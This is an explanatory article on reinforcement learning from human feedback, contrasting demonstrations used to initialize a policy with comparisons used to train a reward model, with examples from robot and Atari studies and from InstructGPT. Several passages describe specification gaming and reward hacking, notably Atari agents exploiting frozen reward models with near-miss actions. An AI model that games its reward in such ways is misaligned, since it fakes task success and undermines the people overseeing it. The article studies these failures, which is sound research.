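# Using demonstrations to initialize the policy and comparisons to learn the reward

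## What does it mean to give demonstrations and comparisons separate jobs?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. The method works well when someone can write down a formula for the reward. Nobody can do this for much of what people want from a robot or a chatbot, and a formula that is slightly wrong can produce bad behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts how a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table instead. A simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles.

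People can teach a system by demonstrating a task while the system records it, or by comparing two attempts and picking the better one. Many systems use both kinds of data. In one common arrangement, found in game-playing programs, robots and language models, demonstrations train the policy, the part that acts, and comparisons train the reward model, the part that scores behavior.

### Policies and rewards

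The policy is the part that acts. It takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action, and today it is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the idea with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The reward depends only on the room temperature, not on how the heater is used to reach it.

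A policy and a reward can exist independently. A policy can be trained just to copy what somebody did, and we can write down a reward for a task that no existing policy can do. For a robot or a car, a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, and the reward is a score for that trajectory. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the complete answer, and the answer usually gets a single score.

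### What each kind of data trains

Suppose a driver wants to teach an automated car, and the car has just two ways of taking a certain road, fast and careful. At the wheel, over ten recorded trips, the driver goes fast nine times and carefully once. Later the same driver watches pairs of clips, one in each style, and picks the careful one four times in five. (The numbers are invented.)

The most direct use of the recorded trips is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did. The quantity to minimize is

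$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, s a recorded situation, a the action the person took in it, and π the policy, with adjustable parameters θ. For each action the person took, the formula adds a penalty that grows as the policy's probability for that action shrinks. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the total penalty is smallest when the policy's probabilities match the demonstrator's frequencies. The cloned car therefore drives fast 90 percent of the time. The formula doesn't measure whether driving fast is good, so the policy learns the demonstrator's mistakes along with the skill.

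For language models, the same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning. The demonstrations are example answers. People used to write them, but Lambert notes that stronger models now write most of them. The action at each step is the next word or piece of a word.

Comparisons need a bridge from "this one is better" to a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

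The left side is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and r is the reward. Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring A equal A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the judge has a 50 percent chance of preferring either option. A gap of 1 gives a 73 percent chance of preferring the option with the higher reward, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. To train a reward model, engineers adjust a network until this formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The driver's four-to-one odds correspond to a gap of log 4, or about 1.39, in favour of careful.

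This formula depends only on the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward wouldn't change any prediction, so comparisons never establish that anything is good in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair may be the less wrong of two wrong ones. The formula also treats the one time in five when the driver picked the fast clip as noise around a fixed preference. If the driver had a reason that the reward model has no access to, such as an empty road, the formula averages over it.

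Comparisons are worth collecting, even though a demonstration carries much more detail, mostly because judging a behavior is easier than performing it. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why comparison data works so well in language models. In robotics, judging also takes less physical effort. For *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), 12 people taught a robot by answering comparison questions, and another 12 gave corrective demonstrations by pushing the arm through the motion. The average rating of physical demand was 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations, and there was no evidence that answering questions took more mental work.

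Once there is a reward model, reinforcement learning can train the policy to score well on it. The standard objective for language models has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers y that the policy gives to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the one training started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the behaviours the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes each behaviour than the reference policy does. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference policy drives carefully one time in ten, a policy that always drives carefully has a divergence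 of log 10, about 2.3. The weight β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, based on a limited number of judgments. A policy optimized hard enough against it tends to find behaviour that scores well but that people dislike. The best policy under the penalty is a compromise between maximizing the reward and staying close to the reference policy, and a larger β keeps it closer to the reference policy.

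### One reward from both sources, or one job each

An older and in some ways more natural approach treats demonstrations and comparisons as two kinds of evidence about the reward function a person has in mind. Both the person's actions and their preferences give clues to it, so this approach fits one reward to all the data. We call this the single-likelihood design. A clear example is DemPref, a method for teaching robots. Palan and colleagues introduced it, and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues worked it out in full in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020).

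DemPref assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features. In its driving simulation the features are distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and the smallest gap to another car, so that learning what a driver wants comes down to learning four weights, written together as ω. The program keeps a probability distribution over ω, its belief, and at the outset every set of weights is equally likely. Demonstrations then shift the belief by Bayes' rule:

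$$b^0(\omega) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega\cdot\sum_{\xi\in D}\Phi(\xi)\Big)\,P(\omega)$$

Φ(ξ) stands for the feature totals of a demonstrated trajectory ξ, and P(ω) for the flat starting belief. The formula assumes that the probability of a person producing a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. How steeply it rises depends on the rationality coefficient β<sup>D</sup>, which is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. The demonstrator is modeled as acting almost at random when β<sup>D</sup> is near zero and as close to perfect when it is high.

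Then come the comparisons. The program picks two trajectories that should be informative and also easy to tell apart, the person chooses one, and the belief changes again:

$$b^{i+1}(\omega) \;\propto\; P(q_i \mid Q_i,\omega)\; b^i(\omega)$$

Q is the question, q is the answer, and P is the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer given weights ω. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward only after the last question. This step does not use the demonstrations directly.

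Bıyık and colleagues call the demonstrations a prior, which Bayes' rule multiplies by the evidence from later answers. The demonstrations therefore still count after the answers come in, and a given set of demonstrations and answers produces the same final belief in any order. The order matters because it affects which questions the program picks. Bıyık and colleagues prove that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last, since a rough estimate of the reward lets the program choose more informative questions.

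In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 comparison questions brought the learned weights as close to the true ones as 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in a moon-landing game and 20 with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the robot arm, learning was slower with three than with one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations on the arm, since poor ones concentrate the belief on the wrong weights, which the comparisons then have to correct.

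The driver's data pose a harder problem for a design like this than clumsiness does, because the trips and the clips favor different styles. If we set the rationality coefficient at 1 and treat each trip as a choice between the two styles, the trips alone imply that fast has the higher reward, by log 9 or about 2.2, while the clips imply that careful does, by about 1.4. No single reward fits both. The best fit lies in between, depending on how much of each the engineers collected. Ten trips and ten comparisons make 11 choices for fast and 9 for careful, so fast gets a slightly higher reward. Ten trips and fifty comparisons make 19 for fast and 41 for careful, so careful gets the higher reward. Lowering the rationality coefficient would make the trips count for less, but no positive value would make both sources favor the same style.

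The separate-roles design avoids this sum by giving each set of data its own loss, so each loss can reach its own minimum. First, behavioural cloning trains a policy on the demonstrations, which in the driver's case are the nine fast trips. Next, people compare pairs of behaviours, and engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, which here are the careful choices. Finally, reinforcement learning starts from the cloned policy and trains it to increase its score from the reward model, usually with a KL penalty.

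| | Single-likelihood design | Separate-roles design |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations change | the estimate of the reward | the policy |
| Comparisons change | the same estimate | the reward model |
| The policy comes from | reinforcement learning on the fitted reward | cloning, then reinforcement learning on the reward model |
| With the driver's data | one reward has to fit "fast 9 times in 10" and "careful 4 times in 5" | the policy starts out fast 9 times in 10; the reward favours careful by 1.39 |

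People easily confuse the two designs because both tend to use demonstrations first. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning with preferences as the standard approach, and it lists DemPref under that approach beside work in which demonstrations train a policy. This grouping is accurate about the order of training, but DemPref uses demonstrations as evidence of what the person wants, which shifts its estimate of the reward. In the separate-roles design, demonstrations are supposed to teach the policy only how to act. Brown and colleagues also worry that training in sequence can lose information that only the demonstrations contain, which is part of their case for a newer method that fits one reward to both sources at once.

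In practice, the two jobs are not completely separate. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the supervised fine-tuned language model often initializes the reward model as well as the policy. In such cases, the reward model has already been trained on the demonstrations. Its scores still come from fitting comparisons, so the demonstrations influence it much less than they would through a term in its objective.

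### Why one person's two lessons can differ

Sometimes the demonstrator just can't do the thing well. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people steer a robot arm from a keyboard towards a goal, around an obstacle and low over the table. Many struggled ("I had a hard time controlling the robot", one wrote). Each participant trained the robot with five demonstrations alone and, separately, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants judged that the robot with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use. In several cases the reward learned from demonstrations alone put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that the robot, in a new layout, never reached for the goal. (Comparisons weren't painless either: each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and participants did not rate the combined system as easier.)

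A demonstrator may also be unable to perform the motion they would prefer. Palan and colleagues note that many controllers have fewer degrees of freedom than the robots they steer, so even a skilled operator cannot produce some good motions. A comparison can show the person such a motion. The first version of DemPref used this by keeping the person's own demonstration as one of the options in later questions. If the person preferred a computer-generated trajectory, it replaced the demonstration.

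Habit is another cause. Bıyık and colleagues cite experiments by Kwon and colleagues in which people facing risky choices consistently favoured caution or gambling, depending on the possible gains and losses, even when this made their actions worse. Comparisons can also be at fault. Lambert lists several biases found in preference data, including a preference for long answers and for flattery.

The most interesting case is a person who acts competently but sincerely judges by a standard they don't follow. Driving became the standard example through *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), a simulator study that first appeared at a conference in 2017. It tested whether people want a car that drives the way they do, as earlier work on teaching cars to drive had mostly assumed.

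The researchers recruited 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile track with 14 traffic situations, such as merging back into a lane or turning at a light. In a second session on a later date, the same students rode as passengers while the car drove through some of these situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. The students didn't know that their own style was included. Pilot participants had recognized their own driving from the jerky steering and braking, so the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed the recorded paths. After each of four test tasks, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday preference and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score for each style from measurements such as distance to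 the car ahead, braking distance and speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and overall the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own driving (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, 80 to 93 percent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, while 46 to 67 percent failed to identify their own. The style people believed was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One participant, riding in a replay of their own driving, said the car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

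This small study deserves only moderate weight. The main test treats some sixty combinations of person and task as separate data points although they come from 15 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The effect was significant on two of the four tasks, and on one of the others the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. The simulator gave no sense of motion, and the study used only four driving styles. Passengers gave ratings rather than pairwise choices, so the study doesn't measure the kind of comparison used to train a reward model.

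Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, conclude that it is still an open question whether drivers want a car that drives like them. They cite two studies in which drivers favoured a style like their own and two in which they wanted a more defensive one. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes a study in which people who already trusted self-driving technology wanted a car that matched them. The evidence supports the claim that a recording of someone's driving is an unreliable guide to how that person wants to be driven, but not the general claim that people want a car to drive more carefully than they do. Schwager and colleagues' system therefore adjusts a driver's corrections before using them. When a driver overrides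 the car's speed with a pedal, the system applies the correction earlier on the next trip, because people react late, and averages the driver's speed with the car's original speed, because people overreact. In a simulator test with 43 participants, satisfaction rose and interventions fell.

### What separate jobs might fix

The invented driver is plausible, and the figures of nine in ten and four in five are consistent with several explanations. Perhaps the fast driving is habit and the careful choices show what the driver really wants from a car. Perhaps the driver knows the road and is usually late for work, and a short clip shows the risk of speed but not the benefit. Or driving and being driven may be different experiences, in which case both lessons are correct, one about driving and the other about being driven.

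An engineer who adopts separate roles hopes not to have to choose. The recorded trips contain a great deal that has nothing to do with style: how to hold a lane, when to brake, what a junction looks like. A car that started from random steering would need an enormous amount of trial and error to find any of it, and people could learn little from comparing two crashes. Cloning supplies the competence. The comparisons then decide what the competence is for, and since the trips have no vote on the reward, nobody needs to set an exchange rate between a trip and a click. If reward training did its work perfectly and there were no penalty, the car would end up careful on every trip. (It would not be careful on four trips in five. A policy that maximizes reward always takes the better option, even when the preference for it is mild.)

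But the trips still affect reward training. They produced the policy it starts from, and usually the reference policy in the KL penalty as well. They also influence exploration, meaning which actions the program tries and so can learn from. The cloned car drives carefully on one trip in ten, and it might never do so if the driver never had. If the clips that people compare come from the cloned car, the trips also affect which behavior people can compare. Does the conflict between the fast trips and the careful choices disappear when each has its own job, or does it reappear in one of these places?

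## What happened when the division was tested in Atari games?

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI ran an early deep-learning test of this design in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained a program to play nine Atari games using recordings of an expert playing and a judge who compared short clips of the program's own play. They hid the score from the program, blacking it out on the screen so that the program couldn't learn to read it. They kept the score for themselves, which let them measure how well the program played and simulate a judge with software that preferred whichever clip earned more points.

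In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a program on Atari games using only comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues saw two weaknesses in that approach. A program that starts with random moves produces very similar clips, so the person judging them has little basis for preferring one. Comparisons also provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They expected demonstrations to help with both problems.

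Ibarz and colleagues studied performance and did not set out to measure conflict between demonstrations and comparisons, so any conclusion about such conflict drawn from their scores is an inference.

### The training protocol

The program used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network takes the screen as input and estimates each joystick action's Q-value, the total future reward that would follow from it. There are 18 actions, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value, apart from a small share of random moves. To learn from the recordings, the researchers used a version of this method from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017). That version had learned from recordings together with the real game score, which the researchers replaced with a learned reward.

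Training went as follows:

1. An expert game tester plays each game between three and nine times, and the researchers record the screens and the moves.
2. The program trains on the recordings until it tends to choose the expert's moves. The reward model has learned nothing yet and gives small random scores.
3. The program plays the game, and the researchers draw 500 pairs of clips at random from its play. Each clip lasts about 1.7 seconds.
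4. The judge picks the better clip in each pair or calls them equal. The researchers discard pairs that the judge can't compare.
5. In one variant, software adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips with a random clip from the recordings and declares the expert's clip better, without asking the judge.
6. The reward model trains on all these labels under the Bradley–Terry model. A clip's reward is the sum of the rewards of its screens.
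7. The program trains on the recordings again, because Q-values depend on rewards and there is now a reward model to supply them.
8. The program plays 100,000 steps and learns from the reward model's scores. The judge compares some clips of the new play, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set of labels. This step repeats 500 times.

A full run took 50 million steps of play and 6,800 labels from the judge. The researchers also tried 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. A person would need about nine hours to provide the full set at their estimated rate of 750 labels an hour. The recordings took 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

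### How the demonstrations kept their influence

The recordings kept shaping the policy long after step 7, but later papers tend to describe the study as a simple sequence. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, cites it for showing that a policy can start from behavioural cloning and then improve through preferences, which is right about the order of training.

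The main reason is a term called the large-margin loss, which makes the program imitate the expert. Hester and colleagues define it as

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here s is a recorded screen, a<sub>E</sub> is the action the expert took, and l is the margin, which is zero for the expert's action and a positive constant for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set this constant to 1. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a Q-value of 5.0 and moving left 4.6. Adding the margin raises moving left to 5.6, so the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero only when the Q-value of every other action is at least 1 below that of the expert's action.

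Hester and colleagues needed the margin loss to hold down the Q-values of actions the demonstrator didn't take. A recording shows only one action at each moment, not what the other 17 would have led to, so their Q-values can be anything. Ordinary Q-learning updates each value towards the highest value available at the next step, so without the margin loss it would spread these meaningless values through the network.

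The margin loss also produces more absolute imitation than ordinary cloning, which would copy a driver's mix of fast and careful trips. With the margin loss alone, the best fit scores fast driving a full margin above careful driving, so the car goes fast every time, apart from random moves.

Ibarz and colleagues applied this loss throughout training, but only to the expert's recorded moves. The program's memory kept those moves permanently. It also held a million steps of the program's own play, with new steps replacing the oldest. The researchers gave the recorded moves a priority bonus, so the program drew on them more often than it otherwise would have.

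Suppose the reward learned from comparisons favours a move that the expert didn't make. The Q-learning part of the loss raises the value of that move, while the margin loss lowers it on any recorded screen where the expert did something else. Both terms act on the same network, so the weight on the margin loss and the size of the margin determine how much the demonstrations count relative to the comparisons. The demonstrations keep this influence for as long as training lasts.

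The automatic labels mix the two roles more directly, because they add demonstrations to the reward model's training data. These labels make up two thirds of all labels at step 6 and 13 percent by the end of a full run. In the published abstract, Ibarz and colleagues write that they train the reward model on both demonstrations and comparisons, which is strictly true only of the variant with automatic labels. Without those labels, the demonstrations affect the reward model only indirectly, through the play that the judge sees.

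Unlike in many language models, the reward model did not start from the policy's weights, so the two were more separate in this respect. Ibarz and colleagues tried copying the weights over, but this made training unstable.

### The scores

The study compared four set-ups: copying the expert with no reward, comparisons with no demonstrations, demonstrations and comparisons together, and that combination with automatic labels. Most runs used the simulated judge. The table gives average scores with that judge and the full 6,800 labels. Its column for demonstrations and comparisons together includes automatic labels, because Ibarz and colleagues tabulate that version. The scores for copying alone and for training on the real score come from Hester and colleagues' experiments, which used the same recordings.

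| Game | Expert | Copying alone | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
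| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues report different counts of the games in which the combination beat copying. The count is seven in the abstract and eight in the results section, which includes every game except Private Eye. The counts seem to differ because of the amount of feedback. The combination won in eight games for at least one number of labels, in seven with only about 1,000 labels, and in six under every condition. The discussion section gives the 1,000-label count, which the abstract probably repeats. None of these counts includes Private Eye, although the table suggests that the combination succeeded there with automatic labels.

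Demonstrations were decisive in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress from comparisons alone. In Hero, more comparisons didn't help unless the program also had demonstrations. In Q\*bert, the program did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode of play, was enough for a significant improvement. Random moves in these games rarely lead to anything worth judging, and the demonstrations brought the program to situations where the judge's choices were informative.

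The division worked as intended here, but this is weak evidence that it can handle conflict between demonstrations and comparisons. The simulated judge's preferences depended only on points, and the expert was presumably playing for points too, so the two sources had the same goal but differed in skill. Most of this study doesn't test cases where the sources conflict, such as a driver who speeds but would prefer a car that drives carefully.

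### Where the two sources pulled apart

Demonstrations did harm most clearly in Enduro, a racing game. The expert played it poorly, averaging 641 points. The program scored about 1,600 with comparisons alone, but 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels added. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations "work against the feedback".

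The automatic labels might have caused some of this, since they train the reward model to treat a poor driver as a good one. But demonstrations also hurt performance in the version without these labels. In a further experiment, the Enduro score rose when the researchers phased out the margin loss during training, which suggests that this loss was a cause. Hester and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With the real score as the reward, their program averaged 1,930 in Enduro with demonstrations, while a similar method without them averaged 2,200. The gap is modest and based on four runs of each method, but a faulty learned reward can't explain it.

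So the conflict in Enduro seems to have moved from the reward to the training of the policy, where the demonstrations could lower the score without changing the reward. They didn't fully determine how the program played, since it still scored nearly twice as much as the expert.

However, performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the margin loss was phased out, so the program still needed the expert's moves long after it had first learned to copy them. Similarly, Hester and colleagues had found that on the hardest games, their program drew on the recordings more and more often as training went on. An engineer who uses this design therefore has to judge whether the expert plays better than the program could learn to play by itself. This was true in Montezuma's Revenge but not in Enduro, so a single fixed weight on the margin loss can't suit both games.

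Other researchers noticed the same limit. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) adds a permanent cloning loss to a different reinforcement learning method and warns that such a loss keeps a policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations. To address this, it uses the learned Q-values to account for suboptimal demonstrations.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, blame the margin loss for the program generally doing poorly against the expert. By their count, it beat the expert's best demonstration in only three of the nine games (Breakout, Enduro and Pong). Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Enduro and Pong. The Breakout result was close, at 85 against 79 for the best demonstration.

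The margin loss can't be the whole explanation. Hester and colleagues also trained a program with the real score, no demonstrations and no margin loss. It averaged about 20,700 in Q\*bert, 5,400 in Beamrider and 1,900 in Seaquest, all far below the expert. In Hero, their program with the margin loss and the real score beat the expert's best game. For Seaquest, Ibarz and colleagues point to their decision to hide the ends of games from their program, which never learned to bring its submarine up for air.

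Brown, Goo and colleagues propose an alternative, T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked recordings and doesn't imitate the moves. Given 12 recordings per game, it beat the best of them in seven of eight games. These recordings were much easier to beat than those Ibarz and colleagues used, which were on average 38 times better. T-REX still scored about 32,000 in Q\*bert, more than twice the score of Ibarz and colleagues' program, but it scored zero in Hero.

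### When comparisons did the damage

The result in Private Eye was the opposite of the one in Enduro. The expert played the game very well, and imitation alone earned more than half of the expert's score. Adding comparisons made the program play much worse, even though comparisons are supposed to improve on imitation.

This probably happened because the reward model learned little about good play. Points are rare in Private Eye, so in most pairs neither clip earned any, and the simulated judge rated them equal. The judge and the expert had the same goal, but reinforcement learning trained the program to increase its score from this poorly informed model. That could easily draw it away from the successful play in the expert's demonstrations.

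Automatic labels fixed this problem, and the program averaged 52,000 points in Private Eye, more than Hester and colleagues got from copying alone or from training on the real score. Scores also improved in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is hard too. An automatic label marks the expert's clip as better even when neither clip earned a point and the simulated judge would have called it a tie. This probably helps in Private Eye, since the expert's clip may show a step towards points that come much later. The reward model could learn this only because the researchers relaxed the division and included demonstrations in the reward data.

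The same labels hurt performance in Breakout. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the best strategy is to open a tunnel and send the ball behind the wall. The expert never did this. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the harm to the low quality of the recordings but don't explain how it happened. Most of the labels were probably correct as comparisons, since the expert played far better than a program that had only copied the recordings. Perhaps the reward model learned to give high reward to screens that looked like the expert's, none of which showed a ball behind the wall. If so, correct labels about early play made the reward model worse at judging later play.

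A label that ranks the expert above a beginner becomes less reliable as the beginner improves. The automatic labels covered only the program's first attempts, which limited this problem. LEOPARD, the 2025 method by Brown and colleagues that fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons, ranks good demonstrations above everything the program does, including its future behaviour. That makes sense if the program will never surpass the demonstrator, but in Enduro it would rank a driver who scores 641 above a program that scores 1,600.

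### Human judges

In the set-up without automatic labels, Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips. In most games the results were similar to those with the simulated judge. Play was better with the human judges in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of this was due to carelessness, since people mislabelled 5 to 10 percent of pairs and Montezuma's Revenge is very sensitive to such errors. But people also had their own ideas about good play. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the character's death, which does not lower the score, and the program became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the program sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. To encourage exploration, they also favoured clips in which the program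 seemed to explore in a promising direction, but this led to repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing.

These runs in Montezuma's Revenge come closest to a real conflict between demonstrations and comparisons. The expert kept moving and averaged 33,000 points, but the judges' labels ended up rewarding a program that stayed still. The comparisons seem to have outweighed the demonstrations, even though the expert's moves stayed in memory and the margin loss stayed on. The opposite happened in Enduro, where demonstrations held back a program with good comparisons. Giving the two sources separate roles therefore did not determine in advance which would have more influence.

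The evidence from these runs is thin. Ibarz and colleagues did only one run per game with human judges and the full set of labels, and in Montezuma's Revenge they can't separate the effect of the judges' preferences from the effect of their mistakes. The expert and the judges were also different people, so the runs don't show what happens when the same person demonstrates one thing and prefers another.

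### The frozen reward model

In every result so far, the reward model kept learning while the program played. Ibarz and colleagues also tested reward models that had stopped learning. They froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new program from scratch on its scores. A reward model that is already trained ought to make the game easier to learn than one that starts untrained.

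The new program did not do significantly better in any game than under the normal protocol, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, its score from the reward model rose steeply while its real score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such failures, describes this behaviour, crediting Jan Leike, one of the study's authors, for the descriptions. In Hero, the program collected reward for shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it got reward for a movement that looked like the start of grabbing a key, without grabbing it. In Private Eye, it made moves that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't.

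Under the normal protocol, the judge would have seen clips of this behaviour and rated it poorly, and the next version of the reward model would have scored it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops of this kind during normal training, especially when the labels were noisy, but agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda that shares two authors with the Atari study, uses this result to argue for continuing feedback. It presents reward modelling as a way to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, and lists as one advantage that engineers could plug a more capable learner into the same set-up. The frozen models show that swapping in a new learner won't work if the reward model stays unchanged. Each had supported good play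 by the program it was trained alongside, but in three games it failed with a new one. In the Atari study, the comparisons defined a usable reward only while the judge kept responding to the policy's behaviour.

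## How do language models and robots use the same division?

In the Atari study, the judge compared clips and the program imitated the expert's moves throughout training. Developers of language models use the same division, but they usually collect comparisons in a few large batches. They train on the demonstrations only at the start, then use a KL penalty instead of the margin loss to keep the policy close to what it learned from them.

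### InstructGPT

The version that most later work copies is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Continuing a text is a different task from following an instruction, and GPT-3 was often bad at the second. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, make comparisons and judge the results. Training had three stages:

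1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. About 13,000 prompts went into this set, and supervised fine-tuning trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers written by the models. One ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a contractor who had read the prompt once could supply many comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict them under the Bradley–Terry model.
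3. The fine-tuned policy answered 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody wrote or ranked anything. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the score.

The third stage maximized

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

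The first bracket is the reward minus the KL penalty, with the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference policy. The last term, with weight γ, is a cloning loss on GPT-3's original training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. So InstructGPT, like the Atari program, kept imitating during reinforcement learning, but it imitated internet text rather than the contractors' answers.

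The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3 percent of the time, and 71 ± 4 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. About 73 percent of the time, they also preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a full-sized model trained only on the demonstrations. This last result matters more for the division of labour, because it shows that the comparisons changed the policy a good deal after it had learned from the demonstrations.

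This doesn't show that the contractors disliked their own demonstrations, because a clone copies its examples imperfectly and reinforcement learning might only have corrected the clone's mistakes. The contractors' judgments also depended on their instructions. During training they put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A group of people can therefore give comparisons that conflict with each other, apart from any conflict with their demonstrations.

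The two jobs also overlapped more than the three stages suggest. The fine-tuned model was best at predicting unseen demonstrations after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes because longer training raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. They then used the reward model's scores to choose among the fine-tuned models, so comparisons helped to select the starting policy, which was also the reference policy. Demonstrations also affected the reward model, since most of the answers that contractors ranked came from models fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

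### The stages in 2026

InstructGPT is no longer a current product, but its order of training is still in use. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that developers still usually apply the two methods one after the other. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning the standard paradigm. It reports no new training algorithms, because nearly all of the gains came from better data and tasks.

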